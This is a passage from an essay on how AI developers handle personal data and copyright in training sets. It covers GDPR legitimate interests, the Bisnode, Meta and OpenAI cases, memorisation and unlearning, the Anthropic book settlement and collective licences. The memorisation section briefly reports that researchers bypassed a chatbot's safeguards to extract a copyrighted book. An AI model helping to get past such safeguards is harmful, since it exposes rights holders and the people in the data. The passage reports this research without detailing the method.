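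Courts could appoint trustees for one collection at a time. English judges can already appoint someone to represent people in a case who are unborn, cannot be found or cannot easily be identified. If a hospital wanted to license an archive of old scans, a judge could choose an independent trustee, hear evidence about what the patients had been told, and replace the trustee if a conflict of interest emerged. This would require a legal right for the trustee to protect, someone to pay the costs, and a rule obliging the hospital to go to court. It would work for an archive with a list of patients, but a judge could not review billions of web pages this way.

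The beneficiaries are also hard to identify in a web corpus. Collecting societies, which license copyright works for many authors at once, have a similar difficulty when they owe money to someone they cannot find. Trustees could still do some things for everyone in a corpus without identifying them, such as insisting that a developer remove the names of private individuals.

A more general objection is that "data" covers too many different things for one legal form. Marinotti points out that people use the word for personal information, digital files, trade secrets and even AI-generated content, which need different rules. He argues that American trust law does not allow general data trusts and that relying on them may be premature until the law settles which kinds of data can be trust property. Even with the forum post, a trustee would have different powers over the daughter's copyright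 and her privacy.

This is a strong argument against a single trust for all training data. It is weaker against a trust for one kind of record, such as eye scans from English hospitals, where the trustees would know what the data are and which laws apply. Marinotti also argues that if data trusts need new legislation, their supporters should compare them with everything else that legislation could do. Trusts for unreachable people clearly do need it. Legislation could instead give a regulator many of the same powers, but regulators usually have to weigh the interests of companies and the wider public as well, whereas a trustee's first duty would be to the people in the data.

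## Personal data scraped from the web: public notice and the right to object

When developers copy personal data from public websites, no trustee, ethics board or other independent body normally decides beforehand whether they may. In the EU and Britain, the developer weighs its own interests against those of the people the data is about. It then publishes a notice and handles objections, and regulators or courts may check its reasoning later. People can object only if they find out that a developer has their data, and most never find out.

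### What a web dataset contains

Companies rarely disclose what they train on, so researchers study public datasets instead. CommonPool, released in 2023, lists the captions and web addresses of 12.8 billion images from Common Crawl's snapshots of the web between 2014 and 2022. Anyone who wants the images runs a program that downloads them from the original sites.

Hong, Hutson and colleagues (2025), in *A Common Pool of Privacy Problems*, audited about a thousandth of a web-scraped AI training dataset. They searched captions and images for personal details, checked samples by hand and extrapolated the results to the full dataset. They found credit card and passport numbers, and estimated that at least 136,000 images in the full dataset show people's résumés. Some résumés disclosed a disability or the birth dates of the applicant's children. Others gave contact details for referees, who had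 probably agreed only to take a phone call from an employer.

CommonPool's developers tried to protect privacy by blurring faces. In their own test, the software found about nine in ten faces. Hong and colleagues estimate that, across billions of pictures, it missed real faces in at least 100 million. Users can also switch the blurring off. The table lists the position of every face the software found, so someone who wanted a collection of faces could use it as an index.

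A model trained on personal data will not necessarily reproduce it. CommonPool's curators meant the dataset for academic research, and nobody outside the companies knows which commercial models have used it. But CommonPool overlaps substantially with an earlier dataset, LAION-5B, which developers used to train popular image generators such as Stable Diffusion.

Someone found their medical records in LAION-5B and asked for them to be removed. One of the dataset's creators replied that the website hosting the images was responsible, since LAION only linked to them. This is partly right, because once an image is removed from its original site, future downloads of the dataset won't include it. By 2025, researchers could fetch only 9.8 million of the 12.8 million images in CommonPool's smallest version. But removing an image from the site doesn't affect copies people have already downloaded, and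 the caption stays in the dataset's table.

### Refusals that developers miss

Website owners and photographers can at least post a refusal where a crawler might find it. Lee, Hong and colleagues (2025), in *How Do Data Owners Say No?*, looked for such refusals among CommonPool's images with English captions. About 2.6% carried a copyright notice in the caption, the image or the file's metadata, which suggests about 122 million such images in the full dataset. Few images carried more than one of the three kinds of notice, so a developer who checked only captions would miss most of them.

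In a random sample of 955 images, 106 had a watermark. Software that scored 97% on a standard watermark test found only about half of these, and most of the images it flagged had no watermark. A developer who wanted to respect watermarks would struggle to do so automatically.

The researchers also read the terms of service of the 50 web domains that supplied the most images, about 45% of all those the researchers could download. Domains that forbid scraping supplied 60% of that share, or roughly a quarter of the total. Some sites may have added the ban after the crawl. Many did not change their robots.txt files to block AI crawlers until 2023 or later, after CommonPool's snapshots were complete, and the usual program for downloading the images did not check the newer files.

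All these signals come from owners. A photographer who watermarks a wedding picture is protecting her business, and the guests may have different wishes. Similarly, a site owner who allows crawlers cannot agree on behalf of the people described on the site.

### The legitimate interests test

The General Data Protection Regulation, or GDPR, is the EU's main privacy law, and Britain kept its own version after leaving the EU. Unlike several American state laws, the GDPR has no general exemption for information that is already public, so a developer needs a legal ground for using personal data from the web. The developer cannot realistically rely on consent, because it has no contact with most of the people concerned.

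Companies rely instead on legitimate interests, a ground that lets them use personal data without consent if they pass a three-step test. The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the EU's national regulators, set out the test in final form in November 2026, in its *Guidelines 1/2024* on legitimate interests. The EDPB's *Guidelines 03/2026 on web scraping in the context of generative AI* (2026), a draft from July, applies it to training data:

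1. The developer must have an interest that is lawful, clearly stated and real. Building a chatbot to help users can qualify. For a general-purpose model whose uses nobody has settled yet, the draft suggests describing the aim of the development, for instance whether it is commercial or scientific.
2. The developer must need the personal data. If it could achieve the same result just as effectively in a less intrusive way, such as by scraping fewer sites or replacing names with codes, it fails the test.
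3. The interests and rights of the people in the data must not outweigh the developer's interest. The developer has to consider how sensitive the data are, what could happen to the people, and whether they could reasonably have expected this use.

If the third step goes against the developer, the developer can add safeguards and weigh the interests again. It might exclude sensitive websites or let people object before it collects any data. Safeguards that the law already requires do not count as extra ones.

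In one of the EDPB's examples, a company that gathers public voice recordings to sell a voice generator, and does nothing to prevent misuse, cannot rely on legitimate interests. In another, a developer of a text model generally could if it used only material that people had clearly made public themselves, respected copyright objections, limited memorisation, published its sources and made it easy to exercise rights. The woman who wrote on the carers' forum made her own words public, but her father, whom she wrote about, did not publish anything. A developer limited to material that people had made public themselves would therefore have to leave out her post and a good deal of the ordinary web.

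The ICO, the British regulator, applies much the same test. According to the law firm EM Law (2026), the ICO regards scraping for AI as high-risk and "invisible", does not accept vague aims such as advancing technology, and expects developers to explain why licensed datasets would not be enough. That last requirement could be hard to meet, although a developer can fairly answer that no publisher sells a dataset as varied as the web.

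A weakness of both systems is that the developer judges whether its own product matters more than the privacy of strangers, and normally nobody else reads its reasoning before training starts. Ethics boards have their faults, but a researcher who wants a consent waiver at least has to persuade someone else.

### Health data and other sensitive categories

Legitimate interests alone do not permit the use of certain sensitive data, including information about health, political opinions or sexual orientation. The GDPR also requires an exception, such as the one for data that people have manifestly made public about themselves. That exception could cover the daughter's remarks about her own health but not her account of her father's.

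In a 2019 judgment, the EU's Court of Justice decided that the prohibition applies to a search engine only within its "responsibilities, powers and capabilities", which in practice mostly means when someone asks it to remove a link. The EDPB's draft suggests that a developer might benefit from similar reasoning if its scraping resembles the work of a search engine, it collects sensitive data only incidentally, it could not reliably tell in advance what it would collect, and it takes measures to stop the data from spreading. Those measures include filtering before collection, deleting sensitive data as soon as it is identified, and testing whether people can extract it from the model.

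The comparison with a search engine is weak because a search engine sends people to a page and can later remove the link, whereas a model keeps what it has learned. In *Mind the gap*, Jameson, a lawyer writing for a privacy professionals' association, calls sensitive data "a known problem without a solution" because none of the GDPR's exceptions fits model development neatly.

### Individual notice and the Bisnode case

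A company that gets personal data from somewhere other than the person concerned must normally tell that person, usually within a month. Article 14(5)(b) of the GDPR exempts the company when this would be impossible or take disproportionate effort. The company must still protect people's interests, including by publishing the information it would have given them.

To decide whether telling people would take disproportionate effort, a company weighs that effort against the effect on them of not being told. It considers how many people there are, how old the data are and what safeguards it has adopted. The leading case on this is Polish and involved a company unconnected with AI.

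Bisnode collected data on sole traders from public business registers and sold reports about them. It emailed a notice to those whose email addresses it had. For more than six million others, it put a notice on its website because it estimated that registered letters would cost about €8 million. In March 2019 the Polish data protection authority fined Bisnode about €220,000 and ordered it to inform these people. The authority pointed out that Bisnode had postal addresses and that the law did not require registered post.

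Of the roughly 90,000 people who received the information, more than 12,000 (about 13%) objected to the use of their data. If the others had objected at the same rate, Bisnode would have received some 800,000 objections from them. By relying on a website notice to inform them, it avoided nearly all of these. This is rare evidence that people who do not object may not know how their data is being used, although sole traders who dislike marketing calls might object more readily than people who once wrote a blog.

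In December 2019 a Warsaw court upheld the duty to inform people who were still in business. It set aside the order for those who had stopped trading, whose addresses in a business register soon go out of date. It therefore also set aside the fine, and the authority had to reconsider the amount.

If a company has usable addresses, six million people are not too many to inform, and a bill of several million euros is not obviously too high. An AI developer would often have a better excuse than Bisnode because it has no addresses. In an example from the EDPB's draft, a developer collects forum and social media posts going back 20 years, without direct identifiers. Informing everyone would take disproportionate effort, so the developer can instead publish a notice on its website and leave out pages that identify people directly. But a developer that takes recent posts from a closed group of 5,000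 people, with their names and email addresses, has to inform each of them.

The 2009 forum post resembles the first example, except that it names the father and his town. The post's age makes its author harder to reach, which helps to excuse the developer from notifying her. But it also means she had less reason to expect AI training when she wrote, which should count against the developer in the third step of the legitimate interests test. The EDPB acknowledges that people may now know that others reuse what they put online, but few people knew this in 2009.

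The exception also favours developers who know little about the people in their data. That seems perverse, but the alternative may be worse, because a developer would have to work out who the daughter was before notifying her. The GDPR deliberately does not require companies to identify people just to comply with it. The EDPB warns that companies outside research, archiving and statistics should not rely on the exception routinely, but commercial developers who scrape the web will have to rely on it nearly every time.

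### OpenAI in Italy

The Italian data protection authority tried to reach people who would never read a privacy policy. After it blocked ChatGPT in March 2023, one of its conditions for lifting the block was that OpenAI run a campaign on radio, television, newspapers and the internet to tell people that it might have used their data for training. In December 2024 the authority fined OpenAI €15 million, partly for training on personal data without an adequate legal ground, and ordered it to run a six-month campaign in the same media and to explain there how to object as well.

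OpenAI appealed, and in March 2026 a court in Rome annulled the fine. The case is therefore not a secure precedent, though other regulators can still copy the idea.

Broadcasts can reach people who have never used ChatGPT but whose words may be in its training data. However, the evidence from medicine is discouraging. The PAMPer trial also used radio and newspapers for publicity, and nobody interviewed afterwards recalled it. A campaign about AI would be even harder, because it would have to persuade listeners that something they wrote years ago might be in the training data, without anyone knowing which listeners were affected.

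### Meta in Cologne

Meta could notify people more easily because it runs Facebook and Instagram and can message their users. In spring 2025 it told European users in its apps and by email that it would train AI on adults' public posts from 27 May. They could object through a form or make their posts private.

A German consumer organisation asked the Higher Regional Court of Cologne to stop this, but on 23 May the court refused. It accepted that Meta had a legitimate interest in training and that no milder method would work as well. It also gave weight to the notices, the chance to object, the restriction to public posts, and Meta's promise to remove identifiers such as names and email addresses. Because the proceedings were urgent, the court made only a provisional assessment.

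For people who appear in other users' posts, the court relied on the same search engine judgment that the EDPB later used. In its view, the ban on using sensitive data takes effect for such a person only once they ask for removal. Suppose a man posts a picture of his neighbour at a dialysis clinic. Meta emailed the man, who could object, but did not notify the neighbour, who may have no account. On the court's reasoning, Meta may use the neighbour's health data until he asks for its removal.

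This solves a difficulty for Meta, which cannot check every photo for signs of illness, but it puts the burden on the person least likely to know. The EDPB takes a somewhat stricter position in its 2026 draft, where it expects developers to filter out and delete sensitive data even when nobody asks. The document is still a draft, and the EDPB took comments on it until 30 October 2026.

### The British regulator and ten developers

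In *Generative AI developers, it's time to tell people* (December 2024), the ICO complained of "a serious lack of transparency" about training data. It then set up a programme to supervise the largest developers. It chose eleven companies based on the risk that they were breaking the rules, their share of the British market and their use of higher-risk training data (Stan, *ICO secures data changes from 10 AI developers, turns to AI agents*, 2026).

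The ICO reported the results on 8 October 2026. Ten companies had changed how they handle personal data or promised to do so: Amazon, Anthropic, Apple, Cohere, DeepSeek, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and Stability AI. The ICO had paused this work with the eleventh, xAI, because it was formally investigating the company's Grok chatbot.

The changes include clearer information, better ways for people to exercise their rights and tougher checks on safeguards. Privacy Laws & Business' *ICO makes ten leading AI companies change course* gives two examples. Anthropic updated its privacy policy for non-users to explain why it processes their data at each stage of developing a model. Apple said it would add details of its purposes, safety measures and filters to its privacy documents and its legitimate interests assessment.

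A privacy policy for non-users is sensible, but non-users have no reason to visit the website of a company they do not deal with. A regulator can check a written assessment more easily than a vague assurance. Neither example involves a company deleting data or notifying anyone individually. The ICO is monitoring whether the companies keep their promises, so it is too early to say what the programme has achieved.

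The ICO acknowledged that current training practices "present technical challenges" for complying with data protection law, and said it was raising these "boundaries of the law" with the government, as DIGIT's *ICO Secures Better Data Protection from AI Developers* (2026) also reported. This could be a warning to developers that their methods have to change, or a hint to ministers that the law might have to, but the ICO did not commit itself to either position.

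### The EU's Digital Omnibus

The European Commission wanted to settle part of the question by amending the GDPR through its Digital Omnibus, a package of changes to EU digital laws proposed in November 2025. A new Article 88c would have stated that companies can rely on legitimate interests to train and operate AI, subject to conditions. Article 9(2)(k) would have created an exception for sensitive data that end up in training data incidentally. The Commission also wanted to narrow the definition of personal data. According to the European Parliament's *The Digital Omnibus Regulation Proposal*, pseudonymised data would no longer count as personal for a company that had no means of identifying the people.

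The EU's data protection authorities said in February 2026 that they could support Article 88c if it had safeguards, Agence Europe (2026) reported. The member states opposed the article altogether in a compromise text of 15 April, according to Agence Europe's *EU Council definitively closes door to use of personal data by AI*. ztfr.eu's *The Digital Omnibus and AI* states that the negotiators ultimately rejected the article. By June, Truth on the Market, which had favoured both provisions, wrote as if both were lost in *EU Digital Omnibus Hands the Wheel to the Referee* (2026).

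Dropping Article 88c does not forbid training on legitimate interests, so the headline about a closed door is misleading. Developers lose legal certainty, but they can still rely on the general three-step test, which the EDPB and the Cologne court already accept can permit training.

People whose data is used may also have lost out, because the Commission's version of Article 88c would have given them an unconditional right to object to AI training. Under the existing rule, a person who objects to a use based on legitimate interests must give grounds relating to her particular situation, and the company can refuse if it has compelling reasons to continue. Many developers accept objections without arguing, though the law does not require this.

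### People an opt-out cannot protect

The daughter in the forum example would first have to learn that a developer might have her post, and then identify it. The EDPB suggests opt-out lists where people give details that identify them on particular websites, so she would have to reveal to a company the link between her real name and the nickname she used to stay anonymous. Under the GDPR, if a developer cannot identify someone in its data, it is up to that person to supply the missing information.

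She would have to do this for each developer, including any she has never heard of. The site where users downloaded CommonPool, for instance, had a tool for finding and removing one's own data, but the tool could not remove anything from copies already downloaded.

Developers should therefore not treat a small number of objections as agreement. Suppose 13% of people would object if they knew, as in the Bisnode case, but only one person in a hundred hears about the training. Then about one in 800 will object, and the developer may conclude that hardly anyone minds.

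Her father is dead and can't object. The GDPR does not cover the dead, but it lets each country make its own rules for their data. France lets people leave instructions about what happens to their data after they die, and Italy lets relatives exercise some of a dead person's rights. These rules help only if someone knows which company to contact. The crawler may also have copied the post while he was alive and protected by the GDPR, and the developer may have trained on it after he died.

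Even if the father had been alive, he would have struggled to object. He had no account on the forum, did not know his daughter's nickname and had never seen the post. An opt-out list organised by website and username would have had no entry for him. If his daughter had objected for herself, the developer might have removed the thread and protected him by accident. But if she had been happy for it to stay, he would have had no simple way to overrule her.

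Protection that does not depend on a request would suit these people better. A developer can strip names from forum posts or leave out sites about illness. Both measures protect people who have died or do not know about the scraping, as well as those who object. But health pages are useful training data, and a model trained without carers' forums might give worse advice to carers. This trade-off is a reason for someone other than the developer to decide which sites to leave out.

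### Memorisation

A model memorises training examples when it stores them in a way that lets people reproduce or infer them. Because of this, responding to an objection made after training means dealing with the model as well as the dataset.

Researchers have measured memorisation most thoroughly with books, since they can compare a model's output with the original. In *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models* (2025), Cooper, Gokaslan and colleagues tested whether models would continue a passage word for word. Meta's Llama 3.1 70B had memorised 42% of the first Harry Potter book well enough to reproduce 50-token passages at least half the time, but it had memorised very little of most other books. *Extracting books from production language models* (January 2026) recovered long passages of the same Harry Potter book from several commercial chatbots.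 The researchers extracted nearly all of it from Claude 3.7 Sonnet, though they first had to bypass the model's safeguards.

Harry Potter is all over the web, and models memorise text far more readily when it appears many times in their training data. A post that appears once in a corpus of trillions of tokens will probably leave no passage that anyone could extract, which is reassuring for the daughter as long as nobody quoted or copied hers. The risk is higher for someone whose résumé appears on a dozen recruitment sites. Removing duplicates before training reduces the risk, but a developer can't prove that none remains.

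A model can also expose people without having memorised anything about them. The EDPB is concerned that someone could use a model, especially one with access to a search engine, to work out who wrote an anonymous post.

### Removing data after training

The surest way to remove a person's data is to delete it from the dataset and retrain the model from scratch. Retraining a large model after each objection is far too expensive, so developers mostly filter the output instead. The filter stops the model from mentioning the person but leaves the parameters unchanged. People can sometimes get around safeguards of this kind, as the extraction of Harry Potter from Claude shows.

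Machine unlearning is an attempt to change the parameters themselves. One common approach trains the model further to make it worse at predicting the unwanted text, while checking that it keeps its other abilities. The results so far are poor. *Catastrophic Failure of LLM Unlearning via Quantization*, a paper presented in 2025, tested models after unlearning and found that they retained on average 21% of what they should have forgotten. When the researchers compressed the models by storing each parameter less precisely, a routine way to make them cheaper to run, the figure rose to 83%. Unlearning had apparently changed the parameters so little that rounding them undid most of the change.

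Removing one person's data from a training set can lead a model to reveal someone else's. In *Privacy Ripple Effects from Adding or Removing Personal Information in Language Model Training*, Borkar and colleagues (2025) deleted some people's details from the training data and retrained their models. The new models sometimes reproduced other people's details that the earlier models had not. If this also happens in the largest models, one person's successful objection could expose someone who has never heard of the right to object.

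Developers can limit memorisation during training with differential privacy, a method that restricts how much any one example can change the model and adds random noise to mask the remaining influence. In September 2025 Google released VaultGemma, a one-billion-parameter language model trained this way from the start. Google's tests detected no memorisation, but the model performed only about as well as ordinary models from five years earlier. Its mathematical guarantee also covers single passages of 1,024 tokens, so a person who appears in hundreds of passages gets much weaker protection.

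The EDPB concluded in July 2026 that developers cannot easily delete personal data from a trained model. Its draft asks them to clean their datasets, filter outputs and consider unlearning if it becomes reliable. Privacy World's *Regulating the Irreversible* (2026) praises the EDPB for acknowledging this difficulty but argues that its requirements do not always account for it. A regulator could go further and conclude that, because training is hard to undo, developers should give people notice and time to object before it begins.

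A late objection can still help, because developers regularly train new models, often on much of the same data. Removing a post from the dataset can keep it out of the next model. The developer has to remove the post from every stored copy and keep a record of the objection, or the next crawl may collect it again from a site that reposted it.

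## Authors who cannot be found: class settlements and collective licences

Under data protection law, each person has to find out about AI training and object to it individually. Copyright law can deal with a whole group of owners at once, including those nobody can find. An American court can approve a settlement that binds the whole group, and in several European countries a collecting society can license their work. In November 2026, authors began receiving money from a class settlement with Anthropic, which makes the Claude models.

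### How a class action binds absent people

In a class action, a few people sue on behalf of everyone with the same complaint, and the result binds the whole group whether they win, lose or settle. If a bank overcharges a million customers by $20 each, nobody will hire a lawyer to recover $20, so without a class action the bank would probably keep the money.

The absent customers never agreed to this, so American federal courts apply several safeguards. A judge must first certify the class. Its members must be too numerous to sue together in the ordinary way, they must share important legal questions, and the named plaintiffs' claims must be typical of the rest. If the class seeks damages, the shared questions must also matter more than the individual ones.

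The named plaintiffs and their lawyers must represent the rest of the class adequately, which mainly means having no serious conflict of interest with them. The US Supreme Court ruled in 1940 that a judgment cannot bind absent people whose supposed representatives wanted the opposite outcome.

Members must then receive the "best notice that is practicable", including individual notice to everyone the lawyers can identify through reasonable effort. They can object to the settlement, or opt out and keep their right to sue separately. Finally, the judge holds a hearing and approves the settlement only if it is fair, reasonable and adequate.

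The settlement also binds members who never saw the notice, within limits. In 1997 the Supreme Court rejected an asbestos settlement that covered both people who were already ill and people who had only been exposed. The sick wanted generous payments immediately, while the others needed a fund that would still have money in twenty years. The judges also doubted that any notice could be good enough for people who might not know they had been exposed. Most people whose words are in a web corpus may also not know that they are affected.

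### What the court decided about Anthropic

Anthropic downloaded about seven million files from two pirate libraries, Library Genesis and Pirate Library Mirror. Three authors, Andrea Bartz, Charles Graeber and Kirk Wallace Johnson, sued the company in August 2024. Anthropic argued that its copying was fair use, the American rule that allows some copying without the owner's permission.

Judge William Alsup of the US District Court for the Northern District of California held in his *Order on Fair Use* (2025) that training Claude on the authors' books was fair use, and so was scanning printed books that Anthropic had bought. He called the training "exceedingly transformative" (quoted in Sookman, 2025). But he found that Anthropic was not entitled to build a permanent library from pirated copies. He noted that the company kept such copies even after deciding never to train on them again (quoted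 in ChatGPT Is Eating the World, 2025, a blog about AI lawsuits).

In July 2025 Alsup certified a class of copyright owners, but only for the piracy claim. His ruling on training therefore applies only to the three named plaintiffs, as the Authors Guild's *Bartz v. Anthropic Settlement* explains.

The law allows damages of $200 to $150,000 for each book. For the 482,460 books eventually covered, a jury could in theory have awarded from under $100 million to over $72 billion, or nothing if it decided the downloading was fair use. The two sides settled for $1.5 billion, about $3,000 a book before fees and costs.

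### Which books counted

A book qualified only if it had an ISBN or Amazon's equivalent number and was registered with the US Copyright Office within five years of publication. The registration also had to come before Anthropic's download or within three months of publication. The court's *Notice of $1.5 Billion Proposed Class Action Settlement* reports that about three million of the seven million files were duplicates. Of the four million different works that remained, 2.5 million were in languages other than English, and most of those had no registration. Many of the English works also failed the tests, and about one in eight of the four million works made the list.

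The restriction had a sound legal reason, because owners can generally claim the fixed damages only if they registered in time. But it also meant that the settlement covered the owners who were easiest to find. Everyone else keeps the right to sue, which is worth little to an author whose book was not registered in time and who would have to prove an actual financial loss. Some authors missed out only because their publishers had failed to register their books. The Authors Guild reports that one publisher, Macmillan, offered to pay its affected authors what they had lost.

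The most substantial objections to the settlement came from people outside the class, according to Authors Alliance's *Bartz v. Anthropic Settlement Receives Final Approval* (2026). The court refused to consider them because the settlement did not affect the objectors' claims. That reasoning is logical, but it left the writers of more than three million works with no one in the case who had a duty to argue for them.

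### How the administrator looked for owners

The company administering the settlement collected addresses from authors' associations, more than 170 publishers, the Copyright Office, book databases and web searches. It sent letters and emails to 594,945 possible owners and placed advertisements that appeared about 100 million times. By April 2026, owners had filed claims for 440,490 books, or 91.3% of the list, according to the court's *Order Granting Final Approval of Class Action Settlement* (2026). Writer Beware's *Anthropic Settlement Update* (2026) cites estimates that fewer than 10% of people file claims in an average class action. Only 350 owners validly opted out on time, which removed 1,802 books from the settlement.

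The effort to reach authors about the settlement went far better than the publicity for emergency trials, which hardly anyone noticed. The settlement administrator had a register of names, several thousand dollars to offer for each book, and professional associations that wanted their members to claim. Someone looking for the people who wrote old forum posts would have none of these.

The court put the reach of the notices at 99.5% of the books, but notices to nearly 89,000 of the possible owners, about 15%, came back as undeliverable. Most books have at least two owners, an author and a publisher, so a book could count as reached if the publisher got the letter but the author or the author's heir did not. In the court's *Memorandum Opinion on Preliminary Approval of Class Action Settlement* (2025), Judge Alsup noted that all three class representatives were authors or their companies, and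 none was a publisher. He thought they were speaking for all the owners so far, since every owner wanted to protect their copyrights, however they divided the money.

Esquivel, an author in Mexico, heard about the settlement from a friend on 10 February 2026, the day after the opt-out deadline. She said she could not understand the notice, which was in English, and a stroke then delayed her request until the end of March. In its order, the court let her leave the class but refused the same request from a Beverly Hills lawyer to whom the administrator had written three times.

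### What happens to unclaimed money

An owner who can't be reached or doesn't answer is still bound by the settlement but receives no payment, unless a co-owner claims the book and names the missing person. In that case, the administrator may pay that person a share. Otherwise the money goes to the other claimants. At $3,000 each, the unclaimed books would have been worth more than $120 million before fees. By a rough calculation, redistributing this money adds about $270 to the payment for each claimed book.

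Anthropic cannot get any of the money back, so it would have gained nothing from a poor search. But authors who claimed gain when others stay missing, and the same lawyers represent both groups as one class. The court could have required the administrator to hold the unclaimed shares for some years in case heirs appeared. That would have added administrative costs, and most of the money might have stayed unclaimed anyway.

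### Past claims and future training

Owners gave up claims over Anthropic's downloading, scanning, storage and use of the listed books, including any training on them, up to 25 August 2025. They kept all claims about later conduct and about anything Anthropic's models produce. The settlement does not license future training. Anthropic must destroy the pirated files, subject to legal duties to preserve evidence. It stated that the training data of its commercial models included no part of the two pirated datasets.

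A copyright owner who wants to stop future training would have to bring a new case, and Alsup's ruling would not help them. If other courts agree with him, a developer can buy a copy of a novel, scan it and train on it without asking the author or paying more than the price of the book.

Judge Araceli Martínez-Olguín, who had taken over the case, gave final approval on 20 July 2026. She cut the lawyers' fees from the $187.5 million they had requested to $101.6 million. Two firms excluded from that award are appealing, according to Law360's *Firms Cut From $101M Anthropic Atty Fees Appeal To 9th Circ*.

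The Anthropic Copyright Settlement website listed the first payments for the week of 23 November. The Authors Guild put them at $2,203.56 a book, about 70% of the total. *Anthropic's $1.5 Billion Copyright Payout Begins* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the novelist Courtney Milan had received hers. The rest depends on a final deposit, which Faisal expects by about 19 December, a month after Anthropic's shares began trading.

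Owners who disagree about their shares have to wait. For most books the default is an even split between author and publisher, but textbooks have no default because their contracts vary too much. According to PayAuthors (2026), an association of textbook authors complained to the judge in October that the dispute process was confusing and buggy and favoured publishers.

### The Google Books settlement

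Alsup contrasted the Anthropic settlement with a Google settlement that another court had rejected in 2011 because it released future claims. Google began scanning library books in 2004 and by the 2011 decision had copied more than 12 million, many of them still in copyright. It let people search the text and showed short extracts. Authors and publishers sued in 2005 and later agreed to settle for $125 million.

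Under the settlement, Google would have paid copyright owners between $60 and $300 for each book it had already scanned. Google could also have sold whole books and subscriptions to the collection, with 63% of the revenue going to the owners. It would have needed the owner's permission for books still on sale, but could have used out-of-print books in these ways unless the owner objected.

This would have made available a huge number of orphan works, copyrighted works whose owners nobody can identify or find. The original version would have given some of the money from unclaimed books to owners who did come forward, much as the Anthropic settlement does. The US Justice Department objected to the conflict of interest. A 2009 revision added an independent fiduciary to make decisions about the missing owners' books. After five years, part of the unclaimed money would have paid for searches for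 the owners, and after ten years the rest could have gone to literacy charities.

Missing owners would therefore have had their own representative, unlike in the Anthropic case. Judge Denny Chin still rejected the settlement. The lawsuit was about scanning and short extracts, and he did not think a class action should set up a business selling whole books. Copyright normally requires the user to ask first, but the settlement would have treated an owner's silence as permission. Google would also have been the only company with a licence for the orphan works, because a rival could get one only by being sued by a similar class and settling on similar terms.

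Chin thought Congress should decide who looks after orphan works and with what safeguards, rather than leave this to "an agreement among private, self-interested parties". Congress had considered bills on the subject in 2006 and 2008 and passed neither. A legislature could also open the same licence to every company and hear from people outside the lawsuit, including foreign authors and libraries. Chin suggested that many of his concerns would disappear if the settlement covered only owners who opted in. But that would have left out orphan works, whose owners by definition cannot be found.

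Google later won the original case. Courts ruled in 2013 and 2015 that scanning books to make them searchable and show short extracts was fair use, so the missing owners received nothing.

### Extended collective licences

The Nordic countries have used extended collective licences since the early 1960s, at first mainly for broadcasting, because a radio station could not track down every songwriter before playing a record. A collecting society that represents many owners of a certain kind of work negotiates a licence with the user, and the law extends it to owners who never joined the society. Those owners are entitled to payment on the same terms as members and can usually withdraw their work. Norway's national library used such a licence to put most of the country's twentieth-century books online for readers in Norway.

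The European Union's 2019 copyright directive lets member states create licences like these where asking owners one by one would be too onerous and impractical. This condition resembles the impracticability test for consent waivers, but here a society with members in the same trade negotiates the terms, and the user pays. The society must advertise the licence in advance but does not have to notify each owner.

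The directive also has special rules for out-of-commerce works, meaning works that are no longer on sale or never were. They work as follows:

1. A library, museum or archive has a work in its collection and makes a reasonable effort to check that the public can't buy it through the usual channels. It does not have to look for the author.
2. If a collecting society represents enough owners of that type of work, it can license the institution to copy the work and put it online for non-commercial purposes. The licence covers non-members too.
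3. If no such society exists, the institution can put the work on a non-commercial website under an exception in the law, without a licence.
4. Details of the work must appear on a public EU portal at least six months before it goes online.
5. The owner can withdraw the work at any time, including after it has gone online.

An earlier French scheme shows why the directive had to authorise this explicitly. France let a collecting society license out-of-print books unless the author objected within six months of the title appearing in a public database. Two authors challenged the scheme, and in 2016 the EU's Court of Justice ruled against it. The judges accepted that an author's consent could be implicit, but only if the author had actually been told about the planned use, and listing the book in a database that authors might never look at was not enough. The 2019 directive permits a similar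 scheme, so the legislature in effect accepted a weaker form of notice than the judges had required.

Britain licenses orphan works one at a time. Since 2014, anyone who has searched diligently for an owner without success can buy a licence from the Intellectual Property Office, which keeps the fee for eight years in case the owner appears. This suits a publisher who wants one old photograph for a book jacket, but not a developer who would have to search separately for each missing owner in a web corpus.

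### Licences for AI training

None of these schemes covers commercial AI training on the web. The EU directive has a separate exception for that, which lets anyone copy lawfully accessible works for data mining unless the owner has reserved the rights. An owner who cannot be found has usually not reserved them and gets no payment.

Spain's culture ministry drafted a decree in late 2024 to allow extended collective licences for training general-purpose AI. Collecting societies could then have bargained for owners whom no developer would ever contact. Many artists and writers objected that societies would be licensing the work of people who had not agreed, and the ministry withdrew the draft within about two months. In 2025, the US Copyright Office preferred to let voluntary licensing develop and thought extended collective licences were worth considering only where the market had failed.

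In December 2025, India's Department for Promotion of Industry and Internal Trade proposed a compulsory licence, under which copyright owners would be paid but couldn't refuse. According to LiveLaw's *Centre Proposes Mandatory Blanket Licence for AI Training on Copyrighted Works*, developers could train on any copyrighted work they had lawfully accessed and would have to pay statutory royalties. The licence would therefore not cover a developer that used a pirate library. Intepat's *AI Training and Copyright in India* describes a new collective body, CRCAT, that would handle the royalties.

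The committee behind the plan found that Indian copyright law has no clear exception for AI training, according to a summary by the Takshashila Institution (2025), an Indian think tank. The committee wanted to resolve this uncertainty because it hurts both technology companies and creators. It rejected the free exception that technology companies favoured and the voluntary licences that creators favoured, according to *Generative AI & Copyright Licensing* (2025) from the European Commission's IP Helpdesk. It also considered opt-outs and extended collective licences inadequate, Storyboard18 reports.

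Supporters can point out that a small developer would get the same access as a large one, without having to find rights holders or negotiate thousands of contracts. Creators too obscure to get a licensing deal of their own would also be owed payment. But a novelist who objects to AI training on principle would lose the right to refuse, and a newspaper that already sells its archive to developers might get less under a standard rate.

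Nasscom, the Indian technology industry's trade association, dissented from within the committee and asked for a data mining exception with an opt-out instead. Scaria (2026), in *An AI Tax in the Name of Copyright*, asks whether the royalties would amount to a tax on AI. The question is fair if training does not infringe copyright, because developers would then be paying for something they were already free to do. The licence is still a proposal, and Indian courts have yet to settle whether training infringes. Intepat notes that the judges in the news agency ANI's case against OpenAI reserved judgment in March 2026.

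The right to withdraw from an extended licence is of little use to an author who never hears about it, so the two kinds of licence affect her in much the same way. Who sets the price and how long someone holds her money matter more to her. Either licence would serve her better than Nasscom's opt-out, under which she gets nothing unless she acts.

### Who is paid and who is left out

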